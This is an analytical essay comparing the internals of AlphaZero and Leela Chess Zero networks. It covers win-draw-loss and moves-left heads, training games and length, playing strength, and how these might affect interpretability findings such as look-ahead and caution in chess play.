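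Two of the factors that McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's activations seem to store information about a move at the square where the piece would land, although the policy head scores the move at the square where the piece starts. One appears to mark the squares that the player to move could reach, with higher values for better moves. In their example, it marks d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended. The other, in layer 3, seems to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square.

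This evidence is weak because McGrath and colleagues did not validate these interpretations and because the factors concern moves available now, not a move two turns later.

In T82, both explanations are compatible with finding information about the third move of the knight puzzle on h4. Testing AlphaZero for the same move would help distinguish them. The information should be on d4 if AlphaZero handles future moves the way its policy head handles the current one, and on h4 if it stores them where their consequences begin.

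### One number or three

AlphaZero's value head produces the single number v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and Lc0 originally did the same. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, every network since July 2019 has predicted the three results separately. Their probabilities W, D and L add up to 1, and they give AlphaZero's number as

v = W − L

The same v can correspond to many combinations of W, D and L. A locked position with almost no winning chances might have the probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), while a wild position in which both kings are under attack might have (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). Both have v = 0, so AlphaZero's value head can give the same output for two positions that a WDL head has to distinguish.

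Leela Chess Zero illustrates the difference with two drawn games from the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship. In game 53, Stockfish evaluated the position as exactly equal from move 22, but Lc0 estimated the probability of a draw at below 50% until move 50. In game 71, Lc0 predicted a draw from early on.

The two training losses treat such positions differently:

AlphaZero: (z − v)²

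WDL head: −(z_W log W + z_D log D + z_L log L)

In the first formula, z is the result of the game. In the second, z_W, z_D and z_L are 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual result. Czech and colleagues train their WDL head this way, and Lc0's loss presumably has the same form.

If a network mistakes the locked position for the wild one, AlphaZero's loss doesn't increase, because v = 0 is the best output for both. But the average WDL loss rises from 0.39 to 2.15, so training pushes the network's body to compute whatever distinguishes a quiet draw from a balanced position that either side could win.

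AlphaZero's value output v still depends on how likely a draw is. An extra pawn is worth less if each side has only one bishop and the bishops move on different colours, because such endgames are often drawn. The win, draw and loss probabilities might be (0.20, 0.78, 0.02), which gives v = 0.18, compared with (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and v = 0.45 for an ordinary extra pawn. To predict v well when one side is better, AlphaZero has to represent the features that make a draw likely. The WDL head adds a training incentive to represent them mainly in balanced positions, where they don't change v.

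The extra information may also have little influence on the moves in Lc0's training games. Lc0's search still uses one number per position, and Leela Chess Zero gives Q = W − L as the simplest way to calculate it. With that formula, the search values the locked position and the wild one equally. The WDL head would then have to affect the policy mainly through the shared body, if it does so at all.

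The WDL head probably makes little difference to the look-ahead findings, because the puzzles are mostly decisive. Sandmann and colleagues list T82's predictions for the forgotten puzzle in which Black can capture on f1 and mate. In the starting position, T82 gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning, 2.6% of drawing and 96.0% of losing. After each of the 15 moves they list, the probability of a draw is at most 0.7%. With draws this unlikely, W and L add up to almost 1, so v alone nearly determines all three probabilities. Findings about quiet positions, fortresses or endgames are more likely to depend on the type of value head.

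### Predicting how long the game will last

Many Lc0 networks also have a moves-left head, an output that AlphaZero lacks. It estimates how many more moves the game will last, counting each player's turn as one move. In the convolutional networks, the head consists of a convolution and two fully connected layers, with a final ReLU that keeps the estimate from becoming negative.

Czech and colleagues explain that this head was originally meant to help the engine finish won endgames. When a position is completely winning, v is close to 1 after many different moves, so it barely distinguishes a quick mate from a slow one. If the head predicts 3 remaining moves after one option and 40 after another, the search can use that difference to favor the quicker win.

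Training for this output could also affect the body. Two positions with v close to 1 need different predictions if one is a forced mate and the other a long endgame, so the network benefits from representing how far away the end of the game is. This might lead it to follow mating lines, which would make look-ahead easier to find in Lc0 than in AlphaZero. Nobody seems to have tested this. Jenner and colleagues mention only a policy head and a value head when describing T82, so it isn't clear that T82 was trained with this output.

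### Stronger play and different representations

Czech and colleagues compared a single-number value head with one that predicts win, draw, loss and the number of remaining moves. Their loss for the second head was

ℓ = α · (WDL loss) + β · (actual moves left − predicted moves left)² + policy loss + c‖θ‖²

where α and β set how much each prediction counts. They trained both versions on human games with three random seeds each.

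| | Single number | Win, draw, loss and moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss | 0.4406 ± 0.0002 | 0.4356 ± 0.0006 |
| Human moves predicted | 58.50% ± 0.08 | 58.73% ± 0.12 |
| Time per position (microseconds) | 53.35 | 53.38 |
| Playing strength | Baseline | +33.2 ± 19.0 Elo |

A lead of 33 points corresponds to an expected score of about 55%, so the gain in strength is modest, and its size is uncertain. Czech and colleagues added the draw prediction and the moves-left prediction together, so either could have caused the gain. The change of loss may also have helped by itself. Czech and colleagues cite *Stop Regressing* (2024), by Farebrother and others, as showing that value networks generally learn better when they choose between categories than when they predict a number.

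None of this measures what the networks represent. A better value estimate can make the search stronger even if the body is unchanged, because the new head may make better use of the same activations. Policy accuracy is more informative. Both versions have the same policy head and policy loss, so a change in the value targets can affect the policy only through the shared body. The second version is 0.23 percentage points more accurate at predicting human moves. This only hints that its body changed, because there were just three runs per version and the error ranges almost touch.

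The experiment may also understate the effect. In their basic setup, Czech and colleagues multiplied the value loss by 0.01 to limit overfitting, while AlphaZero's formula weights the value and policy losses equally. If they kept this factor for the WDL loss, the draw predictions had little influence on the network's body. A network trained with more weight on the value loss could show a larger difference.

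Czech and colleagues also describe *Chess Fortresses* (2021), an earlier paper by their co-author Hedinn Steingrimsson. It tested networks on positions where the weaker side can hold a draw behind a barrier that the opponent can't break through. Predicting win, draw and loss improved the results, and networks with additional outputs did better than much larger ones without them. One would expect draw prediction to help most in these positions. But these results again measure performance, and a network could improve on fortresses without representing them in a new way.

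### What a probe for draws would have to show

The WDL head plausibly makes the probability of a draw easier to read from Lc0's late layers than from AlphaZero's, but a brief search found no study that probes either network for it.

The closest evidence concerns behaviour. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compares a network from Lc0's T60 family with perfect play in endgames of three and four pieces. It counts a move as a mistake if it changes the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. In queen against queen, the raw network made mistakes in 0.30% of the won positions and 0.03% of the drawn ones. In queen against rook, the figures were 0.15% and 2.0%.

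The high error rate in the drawn queen-against-rook positions may be due to their rarity. Only 3.4% of the positions in that endgame are draws, and Haque and colleagues found more mistakes among rarer kinds of position. The results show that a network with a WDL head can play many drawn endgames accurately, but they don't include a comparison with a single-number head.

They also give an example in which the value head misses a draw. One king move keeps the win and another allows a draw, yet the value is 0.85 after the winning move and 0.91 after the drawing one. If the value is W − L, the network gives a draw a probability of at most 9% in a position that is drawn with perfect play. This may still be a reasonable prediction for a self-play game, since the opponent might not find the draw. Anyone probing for draws therefore has to specify whether "draw" means the result of perfect play or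 the result of actual games, which is what the WDL head learns to predict.

A recent Lc0 network could supply draw probabilities as labels for such a probe. A researcher could run it on a large set of positions, keep only those where W and L are almost equal, and try to predict D from the activations of T30. Without this restriction, a probe could do well just by detecting that neither side is ahead. The probe would also need to be compared with a baseline that uses only the number of pieces left on the board, since that number is easy to read from any layer and positions with few pieces are often drawn.

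If the probe worked as well on T30 as on a convolutional network with a WDL head, that would suggest that a network can learn about draws from the single-number target, and that AlphaZero probably did too. If it worked much worse on T30, the value head could be the cause, but T30 also differs from the later networks in size, training games and squeeze-and-excitation units. Training two small networks on the same games, one with each type of value head, would remove those differences.

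## Training games, training length and playing strength

Two networks with the same body and heads can still work differently inside if they learned from different games. T30 and AlphaZero are nearly such a pair. T82 and BT4 differ from AlphaZero in training and in nearly everything else, and T82 also plays much better than AlphaZero when neither uses search. Some findings about T82 may therefore reflect its playing strength or its training games more than its architecture.

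### How AlphaZero produced its training games

McGrath and colleagues trained their AlphaZero networks for a million steps, slightly longer than Silver and colleagues did. Each step adjusts the weights using 4,096 positions, so a full run uses about 4.1 billion. They come from a queue that holds the latest million positions, with at most 30 per game on average, because positions from the same game resemble each other.

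Every 1,000 steps, self-play switches to the newest copy of the network. Training uses 4.1 million positions in that time, enough to empty the queue four times. Nearly all the games in the queue therefore come from the current copy or the one before it, so AlphaZero always learns from games very close to its current play.

If training uses each position once, a million steps require at least 137 million games. Ruoss and colleagues report only 44 million games for the AlphaZero network whose strength they measured. That network may therefore come from a different training run than the network in the published probe results.

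In each game, the search runs 800 simulations per move. Two copies of one network would tend to repeat the same game, so AlphaZero picks each of the first 30 moves (15 per player) at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search visited it. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the policy's probabilities, which makes the search try some moves to which the network gave a low probability.

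In 80% of AlphaZero's training games, a player resigns once its expected score falls to 5% or less, and the other 20% continue to the end. Resigning saves computation on games that are already decided, but it also gives AlphaZero fewer positions in which to practise the final attack on a king.

### What Lc0 did differently in 2018

Most of the differences that Leela Chess Zero listed after DeepMind's fuller paper of December 2018 affect the training games:

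| | AlphaZero | Lc0 until then |
|---|---|---|
| Moves chosen partly at random | The first 30 | All |
| Games available for training | The latest 1,000,000 | The latest 500,000 |
| New networks | A quarter as many as Lc0 | Four times as many as AlphaZero |
| Search constant c | Starts at 2.5 and grows during the search | Fixed, for a long time at 3.4 |
| Starting value of an untried move | A loss | Based on the value of the position before it |

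Accounts of AlphaZero don't fully agree. McGrath and colleagues describe a queue of a million positions, while another account gives a million games, which is about 30 times as much. The Lc0 developers concluded from the published code that AlphaZero's search treats an untried move as lost, while other descriptions give it the value of a draw.

The random moves probably had the largest effect on what Lc0's networks learned. If the best move always got 90% of the visits, the chance of playing it on each of 30 further moves would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so almost every game would contain at least one inferior move late on. The developers thought this had taught Lc0 to wait for its opponent to blunder and to overrate drawn positions. T30 dates from around this time, so some of its checkpoints may still have this bias. The bias would hardly affect whether T30 represents check or a threatened queen,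 but it could distort a comparison of how T30 and AlphaZero represent draws.

The growing search constant matters much less. With the settings that the developers adopted to match AlphaZero, it is

c = 2.5 + 2 · ln((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652)

where N is the number of visits to the position. After 800 visits, c has risen only to 2.58. The growth affects long searches in matches but barely changes the training games.

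Within days, the project released a version of its software with most of these settings. The developers pointed out that many of them would have no useful effect until new networks had trained with them. The 2018 list therefore describes the starting point for Lc0's later networks, but it can't show how T78 or T82 learned.

### Learning from another network's games

AlphaZero learns from games it plays against itself, but many Lc0 networks don't. Haque and colleagues distinguish the project's T networks, which learn by self-play, from its J networks, which learn from games that T networks played. The J networks were stronger, and the project used them in tournaments.

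Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest transformer, CF-240M, in the second way. It learned from 500 million games that a transformer with roughly 100 million parameters played between mid-2023 and mid-2024, at 600 nodes (positions searched) per move. CF-240M trained for 3.7 million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 15 billion positions, nearly four times as many as AlphaZero used in a million steps. By then, the volunteers were producing far more games than before. The paper's small network trained on 53 million games from April 2024, more than the 44 million that Ruoss and colleagues report for AlphaZero's entire training.

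Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF for 6 million steps on games from an April 2024 run. They used only games played after the strength of the network generating them had levelled off, so Leela-CF never trained on the weaker games from early in the run. It still became stronger than the network that generated its training games.

If AlphaZero overrates an attack, it plays that attack in its next games, loses some of them, and learns from the losses. A network trained on a fixed set of another network's games can learn from such losses only if the other network also overrated the attack, so the games may never expose its own errors.

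The architecture of the network that generates the training games seems to have little effect on the strength of the network trained on them. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that their transformers became about equally strong whether they trained on games from a convolutional network or from a transformer. They concluded that the strength of the network generating the games matters far more than its architecture. But they did not compare the activations of the resulting transformers, so the experiments don't show whether those transformers work in the same way.

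T82's own training is harder to establish. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues found no published account of its data or training procedure, and the available evidence conflicts. Monroe and Chalmers describe the network that Jenner and colleagues studied as an older version of their own transformers. This suggests that T82 learned from an earlier network's games, as their later networks did, although neither paper names such a network. But under the naming convention that Haque and colleagues describe, a T network learns from its own games. T82 also resembles the network that played CF-240M's training games, which was a transformer of about the same size with a slightly weaker way of representing position. T82 may therefore have played the games in that run rather than learned from an earlier network's games.

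Monroe and Chalmers also trained their networks on several prediction targets that AlphaZero did not have. Two of these could affect the mechanisms that researchers look for.

The first is a short-term value, an average of the evaluations over the next few moves with an expected depth of six. AlphaZero's value head learns only from the final result, which may come a hundred moves later. Representing the next few moves would directly help a network predict the short-term value, so this target could strengthen look-ahead.

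The second is a softened copy of the policy target:

π_soft(m) ∝ π(m)^(1/4)

If the search gives one move 90% of its visits and another 10%, the softened target gives them 63% and 37%. To predict this target well, a network must judge the second-best move carefully too. This might encourage it to analyze several candidate moves at once, as Lin and colleagues believe BT4 does. Nobody has tested either effect, and it isn't clear whether T82 or BT4 trained on these targets. Training a small transformer with and without the short-term value would show whether look-ahead depends on it.

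### How much weaker AlphaZero's raw network is

Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and T82 in the same tournament, with 400 games between each pair of players:

| Way of choosing a move | AlphaZero | T82 | T82's expected score against AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1777 | 2292 | 95% |
| Best value after each legal move | 1992 | 2418 | 92% |
| Search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 | 90% |

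The expected scores are calculated from the rating differences. T82's policy alone is only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Its advantage over AlphaZero's policy alone is about three quarters of what AlphaZero gains by adding this search. T82's network may therefore do some of the calculation that AlphaZero does through search. It may also just have better intuition about positions, which would raise its rating without extra calculation.

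The gap matters most for findings from difficult puzzles. T82's policy solves 88.6% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles and AlphaZero's solves 56.1%, so AlphaZero's policy solves between about 50% and 63% of the puzzles that T82's solves, depending on how much the two sets overlap. The look-ahead experiments used harder puzzles, selected so that a weak network fails them, and AlphaZero would probably solve a smaller share of those.

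A small look-ahead effect in AlphaZero on these puzzles could therefore come from its weaker play as easily as from its convolutions. Testing a transformer whose policy is about as strong as AlphaZero's would help to separate these two explanations. Sandmann and colleagues' smaller Lc0 networks, or an early checkpoint of a large one, might be weak enough. If such a transformer also showed little look-ahead on these puzzles, weak play would be the more likely explanation.

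*How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network from DeepMind?* (Lc0, 2024) compares the project's own networks with DeepMind's transformers on 1,000 Lichess puzzles. The Lc0 networks were tested using the value output without search, and DeepMind's scores came from its published paper. With 1,000 puzzles, a score of 95% has an uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points, which is large when the strongest networks are only a few points apart. The test also provides little evidence about look-ahead in the policy, because evaluating the position after every legal move already looks one move ahead outside the network.

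### How AlphaZero's knowledge changes during training

The best evidence that training changes a network's internals comes from AlphaZero itself, because McGrath and colleagues could compare checkpoints with the same architecture and settings. In addition to probing the layers, they tried to predict the value output from concepts in Stockfish's evaluation function:

predicted v = tanh(w · c + b)

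The list c contains a position's scores for material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation so that the weights w are comparable, and they fitted new weights at every checkpoint to see how each concept's contribution changes during training.

| Training step | Change in AlphaZero |
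|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material starts to predict the value output |
| 25,000–60,000 | The policy adopts standard opening moves |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain weight |
| 128,000 | The values of the pieces approach those in chess books |
| Late in training | Space gains a small weight |

These weights describe how the output varies with each concept, but they don't prove that AlphaZero calculates its value from those concepts. Concepts can also be correlated, as when a side with more pieces has more mobility, so part of the weight on one may reflect the other. Even so, the weights on king safety and mobility rise in the same period that probes start to find many concepts in the layers, which makes it more likely that the network had begun to use both concepts.

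Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik gave a similar description without having seen these results. McGrath and colleagues gave him 100 games from each of three pairings between checkpoints. He thought the version at step 16,000 misjudged material in complicated positions, while the version at 32,000 understood it well. The version at 64,000 was better at judging when a king was in danger and when a long-term sacrifice would work. By step 128,000, AlphaZero was much better at telling which attacks would succeed, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra piece.

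Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the researchers had the checkpoints play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. From step 32,000 to 64,000, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. The larger gains in tactical openings fit Kramnik's view, but the differences are small, and with only ten openings of each type they could come from the choice of openings.

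McGrath and colleagues suggest that this order arises because the search gets deeper as the policy improves. An untrained policy spreads its probability over all the moves, so a search with 800 simulations can't go deep. As the policy learns to give bad moves little probability, the same number of simulations reaches further ahead. On the first move of the game, AlphaZero's policy narrows from 20 equally likely moves to the equivalent of seven or eight. Deeper searches then produce better training targets for plans whose benefits appear only after many moves.

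Most of these changes happen in the first 13% of training, so two fully trained networks are unlikely to differ in such basic knowledge just because one trained longer. The later stages may matter more for rare tactics, which the list of concepts hardly covers.

The exact training steps at which concepts appear in AlphaZero don't apply to Lc0. McGrath and colleagues warn that concepts would appear earlier or later if self-play switched to new networks at a different rate, and in 2018 Lc0 was producing new networks four times as often as AlphaZero. The order in which concepts appear may carry over better, since a network can hardly evaluate a sacrifice before it has learned the values of the pieces.

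### Size, data and depth

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves, varying network size and the amount of data separately. With 10,000 training games, networks of 7 million parameters or more started to overfit, learning details of the training positions that didn't help with new ones. With 100,000 or a million games, the overfitting disappeared, and larger networks generally solved more puzzles.

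They also changed the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same:

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The low score with four layers is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. Apart from that, the results suggest that solving tactics takes several sequential steps, with little benefit from more than about 16 layers. AlphaZero and T82 are both deep enough by this standard, so depth is unlikely to explain the gap between their policies. The 16-layer figure could be different for convolutional networks.

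Ruoss and colleagues also compared training targets. A network that learned the value of every legal move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while one that learned only to pick the best move solved 65.7%. The first network had about 29 times as many training examples, because each position has many legal moves. When they gave the networks equal amounts of data, they found that the extra examples explained most of the advantage.

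These experiments measure performance, so they do not show whether a larger network solves more puzzles by doing the same computation more accurately or by learning a new one. They do show that size and data each affect tactical skill within a single architecture, so a skill that T82 has and AlphaZero lacks does not necessarily come from attention.

### One network at many skill levels

Maia-3, which predicts human moves, offers another way to study skill, because it takes the players' ratings as an input. It turns a rating k into a mixture of two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for very strong play:

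e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 lowers γ from 0.86 to 0.5 and leaves every weight in the network unchanged. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, David Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in a 23-million-parameter Maia-3 in turn, at 19 different ratings, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

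centre of mass = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

For example, if a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2, the centre is at layer 2.75. If the layer 5 head's effect grows to 0.6, the centre moves to 3.5, even though the layer 2 head's effect is unchanged.

Litman mainly studied forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. For all four pieces, it moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating.

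Growing confidence in the fork doesn't explain the shift to deeper layers, because the heads that affected blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less likely as the rating rose. For forks, one head in layer 2 had about the same effect at all ratings, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at 2500 as at 700. Maia-3 seems to add more specialised computation at high ratings while keeping the simpler computation it uses at low ones.

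The shift has no clear connection with looking further ahead. The first move of a mate in one shifted deeper by 0.15 layers more than other moves in the same positions, compared with 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. If the deeper heads were calculating longer lines, the longer mates should have shifted more. For sacrifices, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero.

The study shows that a component's importance can depend on the level of play even when the weights are identical. A head that matters a lot in T82 might matter less in a weaker transformer with the same architecture. But Maia-3 at a rating of 700 is a capable network imitating a weak player, not a network that has learned less. Litman tested mainly one model, though he reports preliminary signs of the same effect in a smaller and a larger version. The test also needs a rating input, which AlphaZero doesn't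 have.

### Whether self-play teaches caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that training gave T82 its preference for safe play, which often makes its last layers reject a winning sacrifice. This preference could come from something particular to T82's games, or any network could learn it from self-play.

The policy loss gives a reason to expect caution in general. Imagine 100 positions that look alike to the network. A sacrifice wins in 10 of them, where the search gives it 93% of the visits, and fails in the other 90, where it gets 1%. If the network can't tell these positions apart, the loss is lowest when it gives the sacrifice the average share:

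0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

The network should then prefer a quiet move in all 100 positions, even though the search finds the win whenever it exists. AlphaZero trains with the same kind of loss, and its weaker policy presumably fails more often to tell such positions apart. This argument explains why a network would favor quiet moves when it can't tell whether a win exists, but not why T82 ranks the right move first in a middle layer and lower in a later one.

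Kramnik's observations suggest that AlphaZero also learned to rate attacks lower, since the later version accepted the earlier version's sacrifices and defended successfully. But he judged complete games played with search, and recognising which attacks fail is different from generally preferring safety.

AlphaZero's search settings could make its policy even more cautious than T82's. Suppose the leading move has a score of 0.1 and c is 2.5. If untried moves count as lost, as in AlphaZero, a sacrifice with a probability of 6% gets its first visit after about 54 simulations. One with a probability of 0.2% needs about 48,000, far more than the 800 in a training search. If untried moves start from the value of a draw, the 0.2% sacrifice gets its first visit after about 400. AlphaZero's search may therefore never try a sacrifice to which the policy gives a very low probability, and training then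 can't correct the mistake, although the random noise occasionally gives such moves a chance.

Early resignation could have a similar effect. In the forgotten puzzle with the mating capture on f1, T82's value output gives Black an expected score of 2.7%. A player with the same evaluation and AlphaZero's 5% limit would resign here in 80% of its games and miss the mate. This would happen less often if the player used the value from the search to decide whether to resign, since the search usually finds such wins.

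T82's caution could also have lasted because of the source of its training games. Sandmann and colleagues found in their search test that self-play would usually have corrected T82 in these positions if they had come up. If T82 learned from an earlier network's games, positions that exposed T82's own mistakes would have come up less often.

Any network trained by self-play probably develops some caution, but how much depends on the search settings and the games. AlphaZero's raw network therefore probably undervalues some winning sacrifices too. It is much less certain that its late layers overturn a correct choice. Monroe and colleagues' two kinds of student would be a good test of the games' influence, because one learned from a convolutional network's games and the other from a transformer's. If the late layers of both favor safe moves equally, the games probably aren't the main cause.

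### Changes that can't be separated

Lc0's developers wanted stronger networks, so they usually changed several things at once. This limits what researchers can learn by comparing the published networks:

| Comparison | Differences besides the one of interest |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero and T30, for the effect of training settings | Small differences in input and probably in the policy head |
| T30 and T78, for the effect of size | Squeeze-and-excitation, value head, training games |
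| T78 and BT4, for the effect of attention | Input, policy head, probably training games and targets |
| AlphaZero and T82, for the effect of attention | Size, input, both heads, training games, playing strength |

The first pair is the best suited to isolating the effect of training, but outsiders can examine only T30. They could instead compare T30 with a new network of the same design, trained with AlphaZero's published settings. Producing the training games would take a lot of computation, since each position requires hundreds of network evaluations.

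The effect of architecture takes much less compute to study, because small convolutional and attention networks can train on existing games. If a researcher also stops training the stronger network early, so that both solve the same share of puzzles, any remaining difference in look-ahead would be hard to attribute to playing strength. This method can't show what a network learns from playing its own games, because neither network would affect the positions it trains on.
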